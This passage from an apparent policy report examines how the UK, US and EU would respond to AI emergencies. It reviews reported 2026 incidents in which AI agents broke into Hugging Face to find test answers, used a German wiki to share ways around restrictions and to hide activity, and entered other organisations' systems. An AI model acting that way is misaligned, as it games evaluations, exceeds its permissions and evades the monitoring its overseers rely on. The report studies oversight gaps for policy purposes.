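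Recovery is harder if the incident happened during training, when the model is still learning from its results. Simply penalising the recorded break-in might teach the model to avoid only the actions that monitors notice. Under the practices, developers should avoid any repair that reinforces the bad behaviour or makes it harder to detect. Before restarting, the developer can replay the incident to test the new controls, and should record the remaining risk and why it was accepted.

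### Who receives the American reports

A developer first has to make any reports the law requires, including those to CISA and the police. Under the practices, it should then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST's AI centre (CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should explain what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it compromised. The developer should also tell every organisation the agent broke into, including any it only passed through on the way to the water company.

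CAISSI could therefore learn about a serious incident late or not at all. Developers still have some reason to report. The National Law Review predicts that courts will use the practices to judge whether a company behaved reasonably, and that the definitions will appear in contracts and insurers' questionnaires. A developer that ignored the practices might lose a lawsuit years later, but that would be too late to help officials respond to the incident.

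It is also unclear how CAISI's advice would reach decision-makers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that Congress give the centre at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its present budget, and authorise it to advise senior officials directly. The think tank also recommended that the White House set clear roles for the agencies that deal with AI. These changes might have given the centre's tests more influence in June, when the government blocked two Anthropic models.

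In September, Senator Edward Markey proposed a five-member board to investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks. It would not be a regulator, according to ExecutiveGov. It could publish lessons that a developer would rather keep private, but it would investigate after the emergency, too late to help officials decide what to do.

### What NIST plans to add

The ten practices build on a NIST workshop held on 14 May and attended by more than 400 people from government, companies, universities and civil society. NIST was responding to the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI incidents to existing response guidance. The main guide is Special Publication 800-61, which NIST first published in 2004 and last revised in 2025.

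The guide covers cybersecurity incidents, so it fits some AI incidents better than others. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a NIST presentation at the workshop, Nelson (2026) explained that an AI system can be the target of an attack or a tool for carrying one out, for instance by writing more convincing phishing emails. But a technically secure system can still cause harm by giving a wrong answer. MeriTalk reported that NIST is therefore considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The earlier example of a hospital program that ranked sepsis patients too low would belong in Part B.

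Workshop participants identified several reasons why responders may struggle with AI systems:

- Ordinary network monitoring may miss a change in a model's behaviour or a hidden instruction in a web page.
- Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that can use several online services, so responders also have to cancel its permissions.
- A model may give different answers to the same question, which makes an incident hard to reproduce.
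- Agents can act faster than people can respond.
- The company that suffers the incident may not have the records, because the model's developer, a cloud provider or a reseller holds them.

Several of these problems need work before an incident. For example, a hospital's contract could require its software supplier to keep the relevant records and hand them over within hours. Participants also wanted permission to audit suppliers and clear channels for contacting them. A small hospital may be unable to get such terms from a large AI company, so government purchasers could help by demanding them first.

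NIST also plans to examine how organisations log what AI systems do and how they share evidence. A new community of interest could hold exercises and exchange lessons, while Task Group 8 would bring together developers and testers of the most capable agents. NIST has set no deadlines for this work. The ten practices cover training and testing in detail, but until NIST completes the work, operators have to adapt them when a finished agent goes wrong.

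### One runaway agent, two countries

Britain's bill concentrates on the organisation that an agent might break into, while the American practices concentrate on the company that was supposed to control the agent.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory reports from essential services and some suppliers, if the bill passes | Voluntary practices alongside existing legal duties |
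| Main scope | Cyber incidents, with a clause on loss of control of agents | Control incidents and near misses in training and testing |
| Who receives reports | Regulators and the NCSC | CISA and the police where the law requires it, and CAISSI and the NSA voluntarily |
| Who advises | NCSC and UK AISI | CAISSI, NSA and CISA |
| Who can give orders | Ministers, to regulated organisations on national security grounds, if the bill passes | The developer controls the agent, though the government has used export controls to block models |

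Suppose a Californian developer is testing an AI agent when it breaks into a British water company, whose engineers notice an intruder. Under the bill, they would have 24 hours to notify their regulator and the NCSC, although they would be wise to phone immediately. They could not tell the NCSC which developer to call, because they would see no sign that the intruder is an AI agent.

The developer might already know about the incident. If it follows the American practices, an alarm alerts it, and it stops the agent and tells the water company what happened. If it doesn't, the NCSC has to treat the event as an ordinary attack until someone recognises the agent's behaviour. The UK AISI could help recognise it, but neither body could order the Californian company to stop its test. If the bill had passed, a minister could order the water company to disconnect its pumps.

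The US government would have more influence over the developer, but the export controls it used in June restricted who could use a model, so they might not stop a test inside the company. In both countries, the quickest remedy would be to call someone at the developer who can switch the agent off at any hour. The three British bodies could agree on these contacts with the main developers without waiting for the bill.

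## How the EU would handle an AI emergency

The EU has a regulator that can order a developer to take a dangerous AI model off the market. It also has an agreed plan for large cyberattacks. But the plan doesn't mention the AI Office or the AI Act, so if a dangerous model were involved in a large cyberattack, officials would have to work out during the emergency how the regulator's powers and the plan fit together.

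Suppose an AI agent gets into the control systems of waterworks in Belgium and the Netherlands on the same night and stops the pumps. At first nobody knows the intruder is an AI agent, so the response begins as it would for any other cyberattack.

### The plan for large cyberattacks

On 6 June 2025 the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet, approved a plan known as the Cyber Blueprint. The plan, *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), covers *large-scale* incidents, which either overwhelm one member state or significantly affect at least two. The waterworks attack qualifies because it affects two. It would become a *cyber crisis* if it seriously endangered people in several countries or kept the single market from working properly.

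The response would go through these steps:

1. The waterworks call their national CSIRTs. The Belgian and Dutch teams help the engineers remove the intruder and restart the pumps.
2. The teams share what they find through the CSIRTs network, which links the teams of all the member states. If the intruder used the same software flaw in both countries, the Portuguese team can warn waterworks in Portugal. The network also advises EU-CyCLONe on whether the incident is large-scale.
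3. EU-CyCLONe, the network of national authorities that manage cyber crises, works out what the attack could lead to, such as hospitals running short of water. It proposes measures and briefs the Council.
4. Ministers decide anything that needs political agreement, such as how to respond if a foreign state was behind the attack.

ENISA runs the secretariat of both networks and combines the national reports. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's own institutions, would coordinate the response if the agent also got into the Commission's computers. Belgium and the Netherlands could request help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private security companies that have agreed in advance to assist. Help should arrive within 24 hours of a request.

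The Council can use the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) for major crises of any kind. The country holding the Council's rotating presidency, Ireland until the end of 2026, runs it. In its lighter mode, governments and EU institutions share information, and the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service write joint situation reports. In full mode, the presidency also calls meetings to coordinate the response.

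| Body or procedure | Who can set it in motion |
|---|---|
| CSIRTs network | The network itself |
| EU-CyCLONe | The network itself |
| Cybersecurity Reserve | A member state, or CERT-EU on behalf of EU institutions |
| IPCR web page for watching a possible crisis | The Council presidency |
| IPCR, information sharing | The presidency, or the Council's secretariat, the Commission and the diplomatic service together after consulting it |
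| IPCR, full mode | The presidency, after consulting the affected states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief |

The Blueprint is a recommendation, so a government that ignored it would face no penalty. The European Commission's original proposal, *Council Recommendation for an EU Blueprint on cybersecurity crisis management* (2025), described it as "a non-binding instrument". But much of what the Blueprint describes has a firmer legal basis. The NIS2 directive requires every member state to have a CSIRT and a cyber crisis authority, and a separate regulation created the Reserve.

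No EU body in the plan can give orders to the waterworks. Each member state has the main responsibility for attacks on its own territory, so the Blueprint mostly sets out who should inform whom.

The two networks recently responded to suspected cyberattacks that, from 11 October 2026, made temperatures rise sharply in supermarket freezers and display cases in several EU countries. The Commission met ENISA and Europol, and EU-CyCLONe members held a second meeting, according to UA.News' *European Commission convenes meetings over cyberattacks on refrigeration systems*. After a new wave on 1 and 2 November, the Commission, ENISA, Europol's cybercrime centre and both networks jointly urged organisations to act at once, according to CERT-SE's *EU varnar för cyberincidenter i kyl- och fryssystem* (2026).

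WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026) reported the joint warning on 5 November, within four days of the new wave but 25 days after the first incidents. National teams were free to warn people earlier. The published accounts of the warning don't link the attacks to AI. Later that month, ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, said that the refrigeration incidents and recent developments in frontier AI models had both exposed operational gaps and a need to share information promptly.

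The national teams also vary in quality. ENISA's 2026 assessment gave member states an average score of 71.53 out of 100 for cybersecurity overall, but only 54.76 for the maturity of their incident response teams, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Agenzia europea*.

Parts of the plan are unfinished. EU-CyCLONe has until June 2027 to agree on a common scale for the severity of incidents. The Commission is due to propose a set of secure communication tools by the end of 2026, and the networks and EU institutions should agree on the set by the end of 2027. These tools would be especially useful against an AI agent that could read its victims' email and learn how they planned to stop it.

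### Where the AI Office fits

The Blueprint gives the AI Office no seat in either network and no specific duty to advise them. It asks all relevant EU bodies to cooperate and to share signs of a possible large-scale incident. Those bodies presumably include the Office, but its staff would have to decide whom to call.

The Office is part of the Commission, so its findings would normally reach other responders through Commission colleagues. The Commission is an observer in the CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe, and becomes a full member of EU-CyCLONe when a large-scale incident is likely to have a significant effect on essential services such as water. Its own alert system, ARGUS, brings together the relevant departments in a crisis. If the presidency activated the IPCR, the Office could contribute to the situation reports for ministers, and the presidency could ask the Office to deal with a particular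 problem.

In the waterworks case, the AI Office might be the first public body to learn that an AI agent was responsible, because the developer had reported it. The Office might also know whether the developer had switched the agent off and how the agent usually gets around restrictions. To reach the engineers, this information would have to go from the Office to the Commission's representative in EU-CyCLONe, then to the Belgian and Dutch crisis authorities, and then to their CSIRTs. Each step might take only one phone call, provided that the people involved know whom to call, even on a Sunday night.

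Information could also fail to reach the AI Office. If the Dutch CSIRT suspected that the intruder was an AI agent, the Blueprint would not direct it to inform the Office. ENISA is instructed to inform EU-CyCLONe if a report it receives from a software or hardware maker matters to a large-scale incident. The Blueprint has no similar instruction for the incident reports that AI developers send to the Office.

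This omission is understandable, since the Council approved the Blueprint more than a year before the AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The omission will matter more as AI agents cause more of the incidents that the networks handle.

### Ordering a developer to act

The AI Office's own emergency tool is Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Restricting a model could mean offering it only to approved customers. Withdrawing it would stop the developer from supplying it to new customers, and recalling it would also disable it for those who already had it.

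The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats these last measures as a final resort, after requests for information, tests of the model and orders to reduce the risk. Under the AI Act, an ordinary case would go like this:

1. The AI Office collects evidence, using its powers to demand information and test the model. Before it can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, its tests must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk at Union level.
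2. The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer.
3. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case.
4. If there is no acceptable offer, the Commission requests a measure. A developer that refuses risks the same fine as one that denies access to its model.

Oddly, Article 93 requires testing before the Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but not before it can order the model's withdrawal. The Commission could therefore argue that it may order a withdrawal based on other evidence, such as records from the waterworks. It would still have to convince a court that the order was necessary and that a milder measure would not have been enough.

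Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product inspection. The Commission must explain its reasons and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the order. The developer can also challenge the order in the EU's courts, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

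### Whether Article 93 is fast enough

The ordinary procedure is too slow for an attack in progress, when the waterworks would need help within hours. Suppose the developer gets ten days to answer questions, the AI Office spends a week consulting the member states and two weeks testing the model, and the developer then has two weeks to respond. The Commission could issue its order after about six and a half weeks.

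The urgent procedure could be much faster, because the Commission can postpone the hearing and order interim measures. In theory, it could probably restrict a model within a day or two. The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 yet, so it is hard to judge how long this would take in practice.

A cooperative developer would still act sooner after a phone call than after an order, so an order matters most if the developer refuses or wants legal cover for cutting off its customers.

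Even an immediate order would not stop every attack. If the agent escaped from a test in California, its model might not be on the European market, and withdrawing it from that market would not stop the copy attacking the waterworks. An order also would not stop a copy that a gang had downloaded.

Withdrawing the model could also cause harm. A hospital in Lyon might use it to triage patients, and the Belgian CSIRT might use it to find the flaw that let the agent in. National authorities and cybersecurity teams are more likely than the AI Office to know who depends on a model, but Article 93 doesn't require the Office to ask them before it orders a withdrawal. A narrower measure, such as blocking requests for help with hacking or closing the attackers' accounts, would often be safer.

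### What the July 2026 Action Plan adds

On 7 July 2026 the Commission published its Action Plan on cybersecurity and AI. The plan has nine key actions, most of which help Europe prepare for attacks.

| Action | Who is responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| EU capacity to evaluate AI models | Commission | 2027 |
| Guidance on giving European organisations access to AI with advanced hacking skills | Commission with ENISA | End of 2026 |
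| Secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity work | ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre | End of 2026 |
| Advice on AI-powered threats and on using AI for defence | ENISA | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Better handling of software flaws that AI discovers | Commission, member states, ENISA and industry | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| First campaign to repair critical open-source software | ENISA | End of 2026 |
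| Competition to develop AI that helps repair flaws | Commission, with ENISA and the EU's cybersecurity competence centre | End of 2026 |
| Computing power for defensive AI | Commission and member states | No date |
| AI training for cybersecurity staff | Commission, member states and industry | End of 2026 |

The Commission also wants member states to apply NIS2 urgently, consider advanced AI when they supervise essential services, and update their rules on reporting software flaws. ENISA found that 17 member states had a national policy on disclosing such flaws in 2026, up from seven in 2024, so the other ten would have to write one from scratch.

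The Commission also encourages states to convert services from the Cybersecurity Reserve into preventive work, such as scanning for flaws. This is a sensible use of emergency services that a state has not needed, because flaws found early can be repaired before attackers use them.

The Commission has published little about its progress on the plan. Five of the nine actions are due by the end of December, but its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* page, last updated on 24 November, lists none of them as finished. The page mostly summarises the plan, so it may leave out completed actions. ENISA got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, which serves one of the plan's aims.

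The action most relevant to emergencies is probably the evaluation capacity. It is meant to give early warning of systemic risks, including in biotechnology, and to support the AI Office with independent tests. The European Commission has yet to launch a call for organisations to run it and expects it to start work in 2027, according to its *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

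The Commission wrote that the guidance on access should also include contingency measures for when a company or a foreign government cuts off a model that European defenders use. This was shortly after the US government had blocked foreigners from using Mythos 5. Such measures would help a cybersecurity team that lost its best tool during an attack, but not someone deciding what to do about an AI agent that was carrying out an attack.

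The Action Plan does little to connect the AI Office to the cyber networks. It asks national cybersecurity officials to work with the AI Board "as appropriate", and asks ENISA to explore ways for AI companies to share information about threats. It doesn't give the Office a role in EU-CyCLONe or propose changes to the Cyber Blueprint.

### Emergencies that are not cyberattacks

Under the Blueprint, an event counts as an incident only if it compromises data or the services that computers provide. The waterworks attack does this, but other AI emergencies might not.

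If extremists used a chatbot to help them make a dangerous virus and then released it, the first sign would be sick patients. National health authorities would alert one another through the EU's Early Warning and Response System, and the Health Security Committee would coordinate governments. HERA, the Commission's department for health emergencies, would help obtain medicines. The Council of the European Union lists these among a dozen EU mechanisms for health, but gives no instructions for cases involving AI.

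The EU's 2022 regulation on cross-border health threats mentions AI as a tool for analysing disease data, but not as a possible cause of an outbreak. Doctors can treat patients without knowing whether a chatbot helped to make the virus, but if the chatbot is still helping the extremists, somebody has to tell the AI Office, which can order the developer to stop it. The police would probably be the first to discover the chatbot's involvement, on a suspect's computer. HERA and the AI Office are both part of the Commission, so they should be able to coordinate once someone realises that they need to.

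The lack of any mention of AI matters less in civil protection, because people without water need tankers whether a storm or an AI agent stopped the pumps. Through the Union Civil Protection Mechanism, a country can request equipment and rescue teams from other countries. The 2013 law behind it does not seem to single out AI, but it defines a disaster broadly as any situation with a severe impact on people, the environment or property.

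A financial emergency could be harder to classify. If thousands of AI trading agents reacted to one another and sold the same shares, prices could collapse without anyone hacking a computer. The Blueprint lists a framework, still under development in June 2025, for cyber incidents that threaten the whole financial system. A crash caused by agents doing what their owners allowed might fall outside it. Financial supervisors would then have to respond with their ordinary powers, and might want the AI Office to explain why so many agents had made the same decision.

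No EU body would obviously lead the response to a loss of control unless the agent attacked computers. Suppose a company gives an agent a bank account and permission to rent servers, and the agent starts running thousands of copies of itself that nobody asked for. The agent hasn't broken into any computers, so the event might not count as an incident under the Blueprint. The American agencies would probably call it a control incident. The AI Office could put pressure on the developer, but the Blueprint lists no crisis mechanism for digital infrastructure, digital providers or drinking water.

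Writing mainly about the United States, the think tank The Future Society argues that governments have playbooks for cyberattacks but almost none for AI, and that "reporting is not response". The EU is better prepared than this suggests, because it has Article 93 and the presidency can activate the IPCR for any kind of major crisis. But the IPCR depends on somebody explaining the crisis to ministers, and the EU has not settled who should do that for AI.

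One solution would be a new network for AI crises that could bring together biologists, financial supervisors and AI specialists, whereas EU-CyCLONe's members mostly know about cyberattacks. The Blueprint warns against creating new bodies that duplicate EU-CyCLONe, and the officials whom the Commission consulted in 2024 also wanted to use existing ones. Their preference makes sense because a new network would compete for the few people who understand advanced AI models, and responders would have one more body to call.

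It would be easier to give the AI Office a named role in the existing arrangements. The Commission doesn't have to review the Blueprint until 2029, but the Council can issue guidelines on how to apply it before then. These could require EU-CyCLONe, the health authorities and the financial supervisors to call the AI Office when they suspect AI is involved, and require the Office to advise them.

The Office would then need someone available to answer at any hour. Keeping one person at a desk day and night takes about five full-time staff, an eighth of its safety unit. A rota of specialists on call from home would need fewer people and would probably be enough to begin with.

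## How authorities handled the AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, officials learned that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into or misused the computers of at least six other organisations. Nobody had instructed the agents to do this. There were five main cases:

- OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, to find the answers to a test they were taking.
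- Claude models that Anthropic was testing gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.
- OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers, and used it to exchange messages.
- OpenAI agents used RubyGems, a public library of software, and according to security researchers tried to exploit a flaw there.
- An OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

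| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to authorities | Public disclosure | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Began 9 July | By Hugging Face, no later than 16 July | Before 21 July, according to Commission officials; confirmed 23 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 7 days to disclosure, 12 to attribution |
| Anthropic's three cases | Before 30 July | By Anthropic, in a review of old tests | Before 30 July | 30 July | About 9 days from discovery at most, if the review began after 21 July |
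| German wiki | Spring | By outside researchers | Report confirmed 7 September, though one account disagrees | Early September | At least two months to disclosure |
| RubyGems | May | By outside researchers | No formal report by 18 September | 11 September | More than three months to disclosure |
| Medicare portal | June | Not clear | September | September | At least two months to notice |

### What the Commission heard in July

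Hugging Face detected the attack itself. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), it announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole break-in, and OpenAI revealed five days later that the agents were its own. During those five days, a company that read the announcement and saw something similar on its own network would not have known which developer to contact.

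The attack was also too large for a person to follow as it happened. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had produced more than 700 agents. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and found no effect on other customers' models or data, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

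On 23 July Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission. He praised the company's cooperation but gave no details, Swissinfo reported. A week later, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express. The officials expected more information and had not decided whether to follow up formally. The AI Office would not have the power to demand answers until 2 August.

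It is unclear whether OpenAI met the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, because nobody outside the company knows when it learned that its models were involved. The deadline was 14 July if OpenAI knew on 9 July, or 21 July if it found out from Hugging Face's announcement. Arnold and Llerena listed the time between the break-in and its detection among the facts that OpenAI's announcement left out.

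Anthropic apparently began looking for similar cases because of what had happened at OpenAI. It checked more than 140,000 past test runs and found three in which Claude models had entered other organisations' live systems. The review shows how one company's disclosure can help another. But Anthropic found the cases only by searching old records, so its monitoring had probably missed them, or missed how serious they were, when they happened.

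### The cases that came out later

The agents on the German wiki made more than 15,000 edits, according to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. They exchanged ways to get around restrictions, finish test tasks faster and hide some of their activity. Reuters first reported the case in early September, drawing on a report by researchers and on people who knew about the case. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as improvised message boards, but disputed some of the researchers' interpretations.

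The published accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the case. Bénin Web TV wrote that Regnier had confirmed on 7 September that the Commission had a report, without saying when it had arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Both could be right if OpenAI sent its report only after the Reuters story and Euractiv meant that it had not reported the incident when it happened. Regnier was not fully satisfied and warned that an incident report can't be a mere formality and has to describe precisely what the company plans to do.

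The RubyGems case came to light on 11 September, when independent security researchers published their findings. They alleged that OpenAI's agents had tried in May to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems to carry out harmless tasks and collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

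OpenAI probably had nothing to report if its version is correct, since RubyGems exists to let people download public files. The attempted cyberattack that the researchers describe, on a site that supplies code to many other programs, might not have been a *serious incident* either if it failed. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI was interpreting the reporting duty narrowly, because it had reported the Hugging Face incident, the worst known case, but not the RubyGems one.

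On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed more cases of its models acting unexpectedly and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. This was five days after the RubyGems findings, so outside pressure may have contributed.

The clearest failure to notify was in the Medicare case, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists among the incidents with OpenAI's agents. The agent got into the portal in June, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. For at least two months, the people responsible for the portal didn't know about the intrusion, so they could not check for other intruders or warn patients. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

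### The AI Office's questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Office also sent the companies guidance on how outside experts should test their models.

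*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the EU AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Speaking in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen confirmed, without naming the companies, that the Office had asked about security, external testing and the monitoring of models.

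Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the Office's questions about the incidents themselves to October. But Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon on 9 November that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic these specific questions the previous Friday, 6 November. Her account is probably more reliable because she distinguished them from the earlier, general requests. If she is right, the Commission sent its detailed questions 106 days after it confirmed the Hugging Face report on 23 July.

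The Office asked about past escapes, using questions the scientific panel had helped to write, and about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A cyber response team would have asked on the first day how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. The Office could have asked those questions by telephone in July, and perhaps it did, but it evidently still lacked full answers in November.

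Virkkunen gave two reasons: the companies' incident reports did not provide an overall picture, and the companies, she told reporters, sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. ECO reported that she admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. A stricter reporting deadline wouldn't help with incidents that the developer hasn't noticed.

On 9 October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel about losses of control at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that test models, according to Punto Informatico. The published accounts of the November questions mention only OpenAI and Anthropic. If the Office wants to know how common such incidents are, it will have to question the other companies and the testers too.

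The legal force of the requests is also uncertain. The Commission can send either a simple request or a formal decision, and it hasn't revealed which it used for the two companies, Hardwareluxx noted. The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. For AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a false answer, Mondaq explained. For models, a company can be fined just for refusing a request, Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web. Both companies replied, so the consequences of refusing haven't been tested.

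People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies", according to a spokesperson. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position two days later.

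Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society and two other groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The campaigners want the Office to follow its questions with tests of the models and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies tell it, because the strictest duties rely on companies' own declarations. The second demand may matter more, since the Office can't tell whether a company has found every runaway agent unless somebody else can look at the records.

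President Trump may see formal proceedings as another attack on American companies, since he has already accused the EU of using its technology laws against them.

### What national authorities did

In an August statement from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse called the incidents "a serious reminder of the risks" and said the models had sometimes behaved deceptively. He argued that developers and users need strong safeguards, live oversight and a plan for the unexpected, because detecting an incident afterwards is not enough. The NCSC directed readers to its existing security guidance.

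The statement gave sensible advice, but it named no company and listed no signs to look for, so it would have done little to help website owners find out whether an agent had already visited. More specific plans followed in October, when Britain promised a team to respond to major agent incidents and the American agencies published their ten practices.

The Bénin Web TV and Euractiv accounts of the German wiki case mention no report to a German authority and no action by one. A German or French cyber agency may have acted without publicity. But the law didn't guarantee that either would be told about the case, because OpenAI had to inform national authorities only "as appropriate" and the AI Office had no duty to forward any report it received.

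American officials had even less right to be told. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report *critical safety incidents*, which all three laws define the same way. Arnold and Llerena explained that three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the test wasn't designed to provoke the deception and the event shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

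The Hugging Face attack might meet some of these conditions, but probably not all. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena objected that officials need a report to learn such facts, so it makes little sense for the duty to report to depend on them. Several American states were nevertheless investigating by November, according to Virkkunen.

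Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement. If OpenAI had reported the June Medicare breach to the AI Office, the Commission could have told the Australian government before September under such an agreement. Without one, the AI Office could still have asked OpenAI whether it had told the victim.

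### Whether the AI Act applies to a test

Before the Commission can punish anyone, it has to determine whether Article 2(8) of the AI Act applies. The article exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

In October several legal experts argued that the exemption covered the incidents because the agents had escaped during tests. Law firms' general guidance supports this view. Quinn Emanuel wrote that a model used only for research, development or prototyping before it goes on sale isn't a general-purpose model under the Act. Weil also considers purely internal use outside the Act, provided the model isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights.

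A Commission official took a middle position, telling reporters that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, "as happened in the case of Hugging Face". Punto Informatico predicted that this broad interpretation could lead to the first court cases over the Act.

Some legal scholars also think that the Act can apply to such cases. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that future incidents may not be reportable. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act.

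The two readings differ less than they seem to, as a few examples show:

| Event | Narrow reading | Commission official's reading |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model misbehaves but stays inside the test | Act does not apply | Act does not apply |
| An unreleased model escapes and breaks into a company in Europe | Act does not apply | Act applies |
| An unreleased model escapes and breaks into an Australian portal | Act does not apply | Act probably does not apply |
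| A model already on sale in Europe escapes from a new test | Act probably applies | Act applies |

The outcome of the Hugging Face case could depend on the last row. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the accounts in Swissinfo and Arnold and Llerena describe only the other as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in the EU by 9 July, OpenAI wasn't testing it before putting it on the market, and Article 2(8) wouldn't protect the company in relation to that model. OpenAI might reply that it had tested a different version, one it never sold, with the usual safety filters switched off. A court would then have to decide whether removing the filters makes a new model. OpenAI's argument seems weak, because the filters are separate from the model, but the Commission would still need to show which of the two models caused the damage.

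For the unreleased model, the wording of Article 2(8) favours the companies because it contains no exception for tests that go wrong. The Commission could argue that the test took place in real-world conditions once the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI never intended to test them there, and it would be odd if an accident turned a laboratory test into a real-world one.

The official's reading is more convincing for the duty to report incidents than for the duty to assess risks. A developer can report an escape after it happens, but a duty to assess risks is much harder to meet if it begins only once the model is inside somebody else's computers. The Commission seems to be considering a breach of that second duty, since people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Its case may be strongest for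 models already on the market, because their providers have to manage risks continuously. Both companies have also signed the Code of Practice, which covers the period before release, but a voluntary code can't widen the scope of the law.

Under the narrow reading, the exemption covers everything that happens in a test, so a company could cause serious damage in Europe with a model it never sells and not have to report it to the AI Office. Developers tend to have their most capable models before anyone else does, and they remove the safeguards for some tests. The company would still have to obey criminal law, data protection law and the ordinary rules on compensation. Lawmakers who wanted to protect research may have considered those laws enough, but they wrote the exemption before agents could break into companies on their own.

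Winning this argument wouldn't settle whether the other cases were reportable, because an incident also has to be *serious*. DLA Piper (2025) noted that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined. The agents disrupted a programmers' website, but it is doubtful whether 15,000 unwanted edits count as serious harm to property. The break-in at Hugging Face did more damage, but nobody died and no critical infrastructure stopped working. Herbosch's warning about future incidents therefore matters in practice for emergency planners, because the incidents they could learn most from may fall just outside the definition.

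All five cases happened before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, although the duties themselves had applied for a year by then. OpenAI and Anthropic might also argue, therefore, that the Commission can't fine them for what they did before that date. The Commission could avoid the argument by concentrating on later conduct, such as a false answer to its questions or a failure to fix the problem.

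The EU could remove most of this uncertainty with a short amendment requiring a developer to report any escape that reaches another organisation's computers, whether or not the model is on sale and whether or not the harm is serious. Arnold and Llerena recommend something similar for American law. They would base reporting on what is likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, and include models the public can't use. To keep the burden small, a company could send a brief notice first and the details after dealing with the problem.

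### What worked

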